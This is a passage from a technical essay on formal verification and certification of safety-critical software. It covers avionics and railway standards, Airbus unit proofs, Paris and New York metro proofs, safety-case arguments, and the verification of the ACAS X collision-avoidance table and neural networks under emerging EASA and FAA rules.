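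A proof does not run the program, so it has no coverage to measure. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four activities that DO-333 puts in its place. Applied to the interlock from Warsaw, they might look like this:

| Activity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Has someone proved each requirement and justified every assumption? | If the proof assumes wheel speeds between 0 and 300 knots, can the sensors send anything else? |
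| Complete | Do the requirements give an output for every input? | Does the specification cover all 16 combinations of sensor inputs? |
| Data flow | Does each output depend only on the inputs it should? | Does the lock depend on anything besides the struts and wheels? |
| Extraneous code | Is there code that no requirement calls for? | Did a programmer leave in a test routine that opens the lock? |

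People have to do the last check, for extraneous code, by review. A practical tool would miss some of that code, and the standard does not accept a formal analysis that can miss what it claims to rule out.

The interlock would pass the completeness check because its specification gives an output for every combination of readings. For the readings at Warsaw, that output was to keep the devices locked. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding missing requirements.

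The supplement also sets conditions for the method. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the main ones in 2010 on behalf of the group that was drafting it:

- The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, so it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
- Developers must describe and justify every assumption.
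- Someone must check that the formal statement faithfully represents the English requirement.
- Developers who prove something about the source code must show that it still holds for the compiled program.

A tool can be faulty even if the method it uses is sound, as the bugs in Lean showed. If developers rely on a tool's results without checking them separately, they have to "qualify" it by showing that it works correctly for the way they use it. NASA's *DO 330 case studies* describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins simulated this process for a model checker called Kind 2.

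According to Brown and colleagues, proof can replace testing for some properties, such as maximum running time, but testing is still mandatory and remains the main way to verify the compiled program. Requiring tests seems right, because researchers have found many bugs in the unverified code and hardware models around verified programs.

### Airbus's unit proofs

Airbus has replaced some unit tests, which exercise one routine at a time, with what it calls unit proof. It has used the technique on parts of the critical software in the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes a contract for each routine during design, a programmer writes the routine in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

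Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give a real example, a routine that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The hardware has a status register with one bit for "busy" and one for "error". The contract says:

1. Read the register exactly once.
2. If the busy bit is set, return "busy".
3. If the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, return "error".
4. If both bits are clear, return "OK".

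The last three lines cover all four combinations of the bits without overlapping, so the contract passes the completeness check. The first line matters because the hardware could change the register between two readings. The proof tool verified the routine automatically. A tester would have had to choose inputs and work out the expected results by hand, and a colleague would have reviewed both.

Brahmi and colleagues, half of whom worked at Airbus, wrote that verification made up about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software. The company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 the team was confident of achieving a 50% cut on two medium-sized projects, but it had no definite measurements, and the 75% target was not yet achievable.

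*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) describes later, wider use of the process. By then, about 60 developers were using it on three new products with 3,315 C functions in total. They had proved 98.5% of the functions and tested the rest. A person had to write loop invariants for one function in ten and finish a proof for 2.3%. Each developer had 12 days of training. Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software that it develops itself.

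According to the presentation, which gives no figure for savings, Airbus saw the benefits it expected. Airbus could have gone back to unit testing, so its decision to make proof mandatory is reasonable evidence that the method is worth using, though not of how much it saves. Dassault Aviation does have a figure, from a smaller experiment on flight controls for business jets. Its engineers used to spend about a person-month per release checking by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the software's internal assumptions. Setting up a formal analysis took about as long, but they could then rerun it almost automatically. According to Moy and Ledinot, the method saved nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one.

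Airbus also found that some developers wrote the code before the contract. A contract written after the code may just describe what the code does, including its mistakes. The same danger existed at Sizewell B.

Airbus still writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it tests the assembled software against them. It also tests the software's timing and interaction with the hardware. It uses CompCert, a verified compiler, so that proofs about the C code also hold for the compiled program.

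### Railway and industrial standards

DO-333 specifies what a proof may replace but does not recommend using one. The European railway standard EN 50128 does, depending on the software's safety integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4 for safety-related functions. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), about the operator of the Paris Metro, notes that the standard "highly recommends" formal methods for levels 3 and 4. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control systems, is a little less demanding. It recommends formal proof at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it only at level 4.

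A developer may leave out a "highly recommended" technique, but it has to explain what it did instead, and an assessor has to accept the explanation. This is weaker than Britain's 1991 defence standard, but it encourages use of the technique more than DO-333 does.

In 2023 the European standards body CENELEC published EN 50716, a railway software standard that merges EN 50128 with a separate standard for software on board trains. The older standards were due for withdrawal in October 2026. In *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) credit standards bodies with encouraging engineers to align their formal models with certification, which made the models more credible as safety evidence.

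### Paris Metro line 14

The developers of line 14's safety-critical software wrote about 110,000 lines of models in B and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada. In B, developers first write a model of what must be true, then write later models of how the program will achieve it. For example, the first model might require the set of occupied track sections to include every section with a train on it, and a later one might store that set as a list of true-or-false values. The developers then prove that each operation on the list does something the first model allows. The last model is detailed enough to translate directly into a program.

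Testers reportedly found no bugs in this software after the proof was complete, and none were found in its first years of service. In 1998 an RATP manager said that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) repeats his remark and presents the line as demonstrating the method's reliability over 25 years. CLEARSY develops the main B tool, so it has a commercial interest in the method's success, but a serious software failure on a busy driverless line would have been hard to hide.

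*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, reports the effort spent on two later projects. The software for the driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport produced 43,610 proof obligations. Tools proved all but 3.3%, and engineers spent 4.6 person-months on the remaining 1,400 or so. For New York's Canarsie line, engineers spent 28 person-months formalising the requirements, and 9 each on refining the models, proving them and testing the functions. Formalising the requirements took about half the total effort, even though the tools of the time were much weaker than today's.

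### New York's Flushing line

The proofs on these projects covered only software. Bonvoisin lists this limited scope as one of the usual drawbacks of formal methods, along with the need for rare skills. New York City Transit was installing a radio-based control system on the Flushing line that lets trains run closer together, and it wanted a proof about the whole system, not just its software.

*System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes how CLEARSY represented each part of the system, such as the on-board computer, the relays or the mechanics of a train on rails, by properties it assumed to hold. CLEARSY then proved that these properties together imply what the operator wants, for example that trains never collide. To find the properties, the team asked the designers why they believed the system was safe, and turned their reasons into mathematics.

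A simplified case with two trains shows what this can uncover. Train F follows train L, and positions increase in the direction of travel. The designers' reasoning might be:

1. L reports a position at or behind its real rear end.
2. The controller beside the track never lets F go beyond the last position L reported.
3. F's computer always stops F before that limit.

This gives a chain of inequalities:

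front of F ≤ limit ≤ reported rear of L ≤ real rear of L at the time of the report

But a collision depends on where L is now. To finish the proof, the engineers need a fourth assumption, that L never moves backwards after reporting. A train that rolls back a metre when starting on a slope would violate this assumption, even if both computers and the controller met their specifications. The designers could fix this by setting the limit a few metres further back.

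Someone working on one component might not notice the gap, because the fourth assumption belongs to no single component. STPA is also used to find this kind of problem, but a prover has the advantage that the proof cannot be completed until someone supplies the missing step. The proof does not show whether the assumption is true. Sabatier and Burdy make the same point when they distinguish verification from validation, which they consider more a matter of human judgement.

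Battelle, an American company, was the independent safety assessor for the Flushing project and a later one on the Culver line. According to CLEARSY's *New York City Metro* (2020), Battelle chose CLEARSY to continue the work on the Culver line. Because Battelle's job was to judge safety evidence, its wish for more of this kind means more than the vendor's own praise. The announcement does not say what the proof cost.

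### A safety case for the interlock

On the Flushing line, the proof was part of a larger safety assessment. In many industries, developers have to present such an assessment as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Some AI companies now write safety cases for their models. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that a safety case has many readers. Assessors use it to decide whether to accept the system, and years later an operator may consult it before changing a procedure. Engineers usually write the claims in ordinary language and often draw them as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

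The main claim for the interlock might be that it is acceptably safe on the aircraft and runways for which the airline will use it. Six smaller claims could support this:

| Claim | Evidence | What a proof about the program adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The analysts have identified the hazards | Hazard analysis | Nothing |
| 2. The specification controls those hazards if the environment assumptions hold | Expert review, and a separate proof that W and S entail R | Nothing, and even the separate proof cannot show that R is the right requirement |
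| 3. The environment assumptions are true | Physics, landing trials, service records | Nothing |
| 4. The program meets its specification | The proof | Strong support |
| 5. The prover is sound and the compiler preserves the program's meaning | Tool qualification, tests | Nothing, because the proof relies on this claim |
| 6. The sensors, locks and computer seldom fail | Fault tree, failure data | Nothing |

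At Warsaw the third claim was false. A safety case would have put that claim in front of a reader who could ask for the evidence, though it would not have corrected the claim automatically. Such a review works only if the reader is competent and independent enough to object.

Safety arguments rarely prove their conclusions. Graydon says that most have roughly this form: the analysts looked for hazards adequately, and the design manages every hazard they found, so it manages all hazards. The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because an adequate search can miss something. An engineer could make the logic valid by changing the first premise to "the analysts found all the hazards", but that premise would then be open to the same doubt.

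### Rushby's case for checking arguments by machine

A real safety case can be very large, and reviewers can miss mistakes in it. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) asks us to imagine changing a sound safety case slightly so that its conclusion no longer follows, and to consider how confident we are that a reviewer would notice. He proposes translating the parts that suit logic into formulas and checking them with a theorem prover, which would leave experts more time for the parts that need judgement.

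He tries this on a published example of a control system with three hazards. Two general rules do most of the work. A system is safe if the claim about it is appropriate and it handles every hazard on the list. It handles a hazard if, among other options, a fault tree shows that the hazard is rare enough and the developers built the software to the required integrity level. For the second hazard, the argument runs as follows:

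1. Reviewers approve the hazard analysis, which classes the hazard as catastrophic.
2. The limit for a catastrophic hazard is one in a million per year, and its software must have integrity level 5 on the scale in the example.
3. Reviewers approve the fault tree, which puts the hazard within the limit.
4. Reviewers approve the documents showing that the software has level 5.
5. So the system handles this hazard.

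Each approval enters the logic as an axiom. The prover cannot assess the quality of a document, but it can list every approval on which the conclusion depends. If someone adds a fourth hazard to the list without providing evidence for it, the proof of safety fails. The check takes seconds, so engineers could repeat it after every change.

### Graydon's objection

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising safety or similar arguments. None provided substantial evidence that doing so brings a benefit, or even that the problem it would solve exists. He credits Rushby as the only author to say clearly that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

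The best available data on real mistakes came from William Greenwell and colleagues, who reviewed three safety arguments and reported 45 instances of faulty reasoning. In 16, the argument gave the wrong reasons for a claim, and in 10 it used ambiguous language. Graydon concludes that none of the seven kinds of mistake they found was strictly a fault of logical form, the only kind a prover is certain to catch.

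The interlock shows how a checked argument can still mislead. Consider two premises:

- When *on ground* is true, the interlock permits the braking devices.
- After touchdown, *on ground* is true.

A prover will derive that the interlock permits the devices after touchdown, even though the first premise is about the sensors and the second is about the aircraft. Graydon illustrates the same problem with a program that "proves" a financial bank is next to a river. If the engineers had used separate names for the sensed and actual conditions, as Ladkin recommends, the proof would have failed until someone stated how the two were related. So formalisation can help people with ambiguity only if they are already looking for it.

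Many readers of a safety case cannot follow formal logic, and Leveson and Thomas make a similar objection to formal requirements. Graydon therefore wants experiments that measure how many logical errors reviewers miss, how long formalisation takes and how well different readers understand the result.

### Assurance 2.0

Graydon's objection is a convincing reason not to require formal safety arguments yet, but a weaker reason not to try them, because three arguments are a small sample and nobody knew how many logical errors reviewers overlook. Rushby's thought experiment would be worth running as a real experiment.

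In 2020 Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, proposed a set of changes to safety cases that they called Assurance 2.0. They keep the claims in ordinary language, which partly addresses Graydon's concern about readers. But they want each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. This confines doubt to the evidence for the lowest claims and the written justifications for the steps.

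Developers also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the interlock's third claim, one defeater would be that the tyres might aquaplane. Someone must then refute it, change the design, or openly accept the remaining risk. The case is ready when the developers and assessors can think of no credible new information that would change the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a prover succeeds on 95% of correct programs and 0.1% of incorrect ones. A success is then 950 times as likely if the program is correct, so it strongly supports the fourth claim in the table. For the claim that *sensed ground* is true whenever the aircraft has landed, the proof is equally likely to succeed whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the proof is no evidence. This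 question is meant to catch the most common mistake in Greenwell's sample, which is giving the wrong reasons for a claim.

Assurance 2.0 answers Graydon better than a fully symbolic safety case would, because it directs attention to the kinds of mistake reviewers had found. But he asked for measurements, and Assurance 2.0 is a method. Someone also has to think of its defeaters, just as someone has to think of hazards.

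### From a proof to a failure probability

Regulators often want a failure rate as well as an argument, and a proof does not give one. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby published a way to use a proof in estimating that rate. Their method applies to a system with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Channel A is complex and does the main job, while channel B is simple enough to verify. Sizewell B has a similar arrangement, with a simpler, hard-wired back-up to its computerised protection system.

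Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be a mistake, because they may both fail in the same difficult situations, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation it could meet in service. Let *a* be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, such as a signal to shut down the reactor, and let *q* be the probability that B is imperfect. The bound follows in four steps:

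1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect this cannot happen, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives. Once we know *a*, learning which it is tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on a random demand. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

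P(system fails) ≤ *a* × *q*

Suppose A has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Testers could support that figure with 95% confidence by running about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. If the assessors also think there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. To support that figure directly, the testers would need about 300,000 demands without a failure.

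The fourth step treats *a* and *q* as known, but in practice they are estimates, and one mistake can make both wrong. If the same engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, they may have built the misunderstanding into both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability *c* that some shared mistake defeats both channels, and assuming that the system then always fails:

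P(system fails) ≤ *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *q*

With *c* at 1 in 10,000, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared mistake. A more thorough proof about B would hardly change the bound. At Warsaw, two verified channels that relied on the struts and wheels would both have stayed locked.

The calculation has other conditions:

- "Perfect" refers to what safety requires, so a channel that correctly implements a bad specification is imperfect.
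- Assessors have to account for random hardware failures in B separately.
- The tests of A must resemble the demands it will meet in service.
- B must not do harm by acting when it shouldn't.

The last condition is easier to meet in a power station than in an aircraft. Shutting down a power station unnecessarily mostly costs money, but a back-up channel that opened the interlock's locks in flight could destroy the aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of such unwanted actions separately, and the first channel gives no protection against them.

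The value of *q* is the hardest part to justify. An assessor might estimate, by judgement rather than measurement, a 0.7% chance of a wrong requirement, 0.2% of a false assumption about the hardware and 0.1% of a fault in the prover or compiler, which gives at most 1% in total. Fonseca's team found bugs in all three verified systems it examined, which is a reason for caution, although those systems were far more complicated than a good back-up channel should be. A value of 1 in 100 may be defensible for a very small program. If the main channel fails once in 100,000 hours, *q* would have to be 1 in 10,000 to meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a value that low.

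## Aircraft with learned components

The proofs so far covered programs that people wrote to meet a specification. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training, and engineers often choose one because they cannot write down the rule they want. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility as a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Collision avoidance is easier to start with because everyone agrees on the main requirement. Researchers have studied one family of systems, ACAS X, first as a table of numbers and then as a set of neural networks.

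### The ACAS X lookup table

ACAS X is the FAA's redesign of TCAS, the collision warning system whose requirements Leveson's group formalised. The designers of TCAS reasoned about the geometry of flight paths. The designers of ACAS X instead described an encounter by the probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. They assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to each advisory, because needless alerts disturb pilots. A computer then calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation.

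The result is a table covering about 649 billion combinations of distance, direction, speed, relative altitude and previous advisory. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring entries and usually issues the advisory with the best score, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". Reviewers can't read the rules for when to climb because nobody wrote any.

### Regions where advice is safe

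Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the ACAS X developers and looked for a way around the table's size. For each advisory, they worked out the situations in which following it would prevent a near collision. They assumed that:

- both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the other aircraft (the "intruder") also keeps a constant vertical speed
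- the sensors are perfect
- the pilot starts to comply within a set time, and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching the advised rate.

Suppose an intruder is 4,500 feet ahead at the same altitude, both aircraft are flying level, and they are closing at 400 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally from 10 to 12.5 seconds from now. The pilot receives the advice "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", which is 25 feet per second. Reaching that rate takes about 3 seconds, and after *t* seconds the aircraft has gained at least 25*t* − 39 feet. At 10 seconds that is 211 feet, so the advice is safe. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react, the gain by then is only 86 feet and the advice is too late.

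In general, let *r* be the horizontal distance to an intruder straight ahead, *c* the closing speed, *h* the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft, and *H*(*t*) the least height the pilot's aircraft can have gained on the intruder by time *t*. An advisory to climb is safe if, at every future moment:

|*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *H*(*t*) − *h* > 100

The team used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that no near collision can occur if the encounter starts in the safe region for the current advisory and the system switches only to advisories that are safe at that moment. The proof covers any number of switches, as the induction for the interlock covered any number of steps. They wrote each region in two forms, one that suited the proof and one that a computer could check quickly, and proved them equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions*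 (2026) revisits the theorem and stresses that all the ACAS X models depend on how the safe region is defined.

### Counterexamples in the table

The team then compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all 649 billion points. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe. At the other points, either the advice was safe or no available advisory was. The 2.3% is not the probability of bad advice in flight, partly because the designers placed points closer together where encounters may be more dangerous.

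In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. Without advice, the two aircraft would swap altitudes while still far apart, and the pilot would pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending and the aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers set out to improve.

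Many counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can correct its advice later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin and colleagues defined wider regions in which a later advisory could still prevent the near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how they modelled the pilot. They report that the ACAS X team had already found one of the "do not climb" problems independently in simulation. The proof supplied a definition of unsafe advice that a computer could apply to the whole table.

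The comparison tests only the table's points and proves nothing about the gaps between them. Suppose three advisories, A, B and C, score 10, 0 and 6 at one point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next, where higher is better. Halfway between, they score 5, 5 and 6, so the system chooses C, which was not the best at either point. The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground. Another weakness is the assumption that intruders fly straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses this by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too.

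### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advice: turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Its table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the table in less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs and gives a score to each of the five advisories, and the lowest score is best.

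Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if that is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids trying most of them. It searches for an input that would break a property, and if it can rule out every such input, the property holds. For example, a tiny network might have one input *x* and two neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), whose outputs it adds. To prove that the result is at least 1 whenever *x* is between 1 and 2, the solver looks for a result below 1. Since *x* is positive, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the result is *x*, which cannot be below 1. If *x* could range from −1 to 2, the solver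 might have to treat positive and negative values separately. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of a network's neurons in this way was often enough to settle the rest.

They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
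| For an intruder close ahead and approaching, "clear" is never the best option | 42 | All proved |
| For a slower intruder close ahead and moving away, "clear" is never the best option | 42 | All proved |
| Four properties of single networks, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | All proved |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
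| With large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The last violation confirmed a discrepancy with the table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That judgment may be right, but it means the property did not express what they wanted.

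The solver also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues limited the error but acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness, which DO-333 requires of a formal method.

### A true property and a near collision

The third property in the table shows how far such a proof is from "no collision". Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading relative to the pilot's aircraft, both in radians, and *v* and *u* the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second. The property is:

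(1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800) ∧ (−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06) ∧ (ψ ≥ 3.10) ∧ (*v* ≥ 980) ∧ (*u* ≥ 960) → score("clear") > lowest score among the four turns

So if a fast intruder is close ahead and approaching head-on, the network advises some turn. If both aircraft are at the same altitude and closing at over 1,900 feet per second, even from 1,800 feet they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about a dozen feet sideways in that time, so the near collision happens even though the network satisfies the property.

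Even with more time, the property would not be enough to prove collision avoidance. It allows a turn in either direction, so the network could advise left one second and right the next. Such a proof has to include how the aircraft moves and the advice the network gives later. Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with Jeannin's safe regions to do this.

### Networks and flight together

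Later researchers modeled the network and the aircraft together. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calculates a set that includes every state the combined system can reach, and checks whether it contains a near collision. The set may also include states that cannot occur, so the method can raise false alarms.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the near collisions:

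1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep the states where the networks would have given the necessary command.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until a path leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

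If no path leads back to the start, the system is safe as long as it rounds its inputs the same way during flight. If a path does, a finer grid will either remove it or reveal a collision in the original system without rounding.

Bak and Tran found such collisions even though they assumed that the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft obeyed every command immediately. A collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks, because a usable system has to handle easy encounters too, whereas a safety proof would have been weak evidence about real flights, where sensors err and intruders turn. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, the rounded system could guarantee safety. The result applies to networks trained on an early prototype, not to the ACAS Xu table itself.

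### How large a network can be

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the range of inputs and the property being proved as well as the network's size, so no single number of neurons marks the limit of verification. On one network that Katz and colleagues tested, one property took 5 hours to prove, another took 50, and an attempt to prove a third never finished. Verifiers have improved since, but the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

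Adding flight dynamics makes the problem harder. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, examines whether such a system can be verified even in principle. It uses a simplified two-dimensional model, and the difficulties it lists include the very large number of possible situations and the cumulative effect of many decisions.

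Rounding avoids the limit on network size because it only requires running the network on each combination of rounded inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) uses it for properties of the ACAS Xu networks alone. The number of inputs becomes the limit instead. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations, which a computer can work through. An image of 1,000 pixels with 256 shades each gives about 10²⁴⁰⁸, which is too many to check.

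Networks that process images therefore need methods that reason about many inputs at once. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Katz's solver to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Nine years after the original result, it still cites the success on ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks.

### Europe's approach to learning assurance

Under DO-178C, developers trace each piece of code to a requirement, but no requirement explains an individual number inside a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for evidence about how developers produced the network as well as how it behaves. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate,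 show that their data represent those conditions, test the trained model, link the evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment and monitor performance in service.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W, because it adds a stage for preparing data, training the model and checking the result before anyone installs it on the aircraft's computer. A research project for the agency, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to carry this out and used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases. According to EASA, it concentrated on three questions:

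- Do the data represent the conditions of use?
- Will the model perform as well on new inputs as on the ones developers tested?
- Does it stay stable when inputs change slightly?

The first question is unusually easy to answer for ACAS Xu because its developers could generate as much training data as they wanted from the table, but a network that copies the table perfectly also copies its mistakes.

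### ForMuLA

Proof could answer part of the third question. In ForMuLA, a joint project that reported in April 2023, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace investigated where formal methods could help with learning assurance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents the results as applying to machine learning in general, with particular attention to neural networks. The test case was a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical part has left.

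Two kinds of property suit such a network, whose estimate for sensor readings *x* we can call *f*(*x*):

- Robustness: if no reading changes by more than δ, the estimate changes by at most ε. In symbols, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ δ → |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε.
- Monotonicity: if a sign of wear increases and the other readings stay the same, the estimate does not rise.

According to the agency, ForMuLA identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet some of the agency's certification objectives. This is a reasonable conclusion for properties like robustness and monotonicity, since testing cannot cover every small disturbance. But a network that always answered "1,000 hours" would have both properties, and a part could still fail before its estimated life is over. Ruling out that hazard requires evidence about how real parts wear out.

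### Rules still in draft

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, the agency proposed extending its separate guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where people may have little or no chance to intervene.

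The comment period for the proposed rules closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

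The detailed engineering standard is also unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee's August 2025 slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026.

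### The American approach

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the roadmap set no dates, whereas Europe's projected fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA's principles include proceeding in small steps and using existing regulations as far as possible (FAA, 2024). The agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The distinction is useful for verification because a proof about one version of a network does not automatically apply to the next.

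Existing regulations alone will not be enough. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning, states that assurance of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American government report from June 2026, still described uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

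One candidate replaces a list of required activities with three "overarching properties". Developers must show that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to an AI system that helps line an aircraft up with a runway. The first property requires developers to show that the specification is right, a task that developers following DO-178C can leave to the system engineers. Developers must still work out for themselves what evidence to provide.

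### From the hazard to the network

For the ACAS Xu networks, the hazard is a near collision that the aircraft could have avoided. An argument that the networks control it would need at least these four links:

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The assumptions about flight cover real encounters | Unproved, and partly false: intruders turn, sensors err and aircraft take time to respond |
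| Under those assumptions, the networks and aircraft together avoid near collisions | False for the early prototype, but achievable with rounded inputs and tighter speed limits |
| The properties proved about the networks are enough to prevent near collisions | False, since Bak and Tran found collisions with these networks |
| The aircraft's computer behaves like the network that the verifier analysed | Needs separate evidence, because both may round numbers differently |

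Researchers know how to repair the third link by deriving the network property from the hazard. They would prove that the network gives each piece of advice only in situations where that advice is safe. Jeannin's theorem would then rule out near collisions under its assumptions. However, his safe regions are for vertical advice, and ACAS Xu would need horizontal ones. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites earlier work that derived properties from the flight dynamics in this way. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested using the safe regions as a runtime monitor, a simple checker that replaces unsafe advice in flight.

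The first link, W in the scheme of W, S and R, is harder to repair. For ACAS Xu, engineers can at least state the assumptions as formulas about positions and speeds, then relax them one at a time. They cannot do this for a network that finds a runway in a camera image, because nobody has a formula that separates all pictures of runways from all other pictures. A proof can show that small changes to a given image do not alter the network's answer, but it cannot show that the answer was right.

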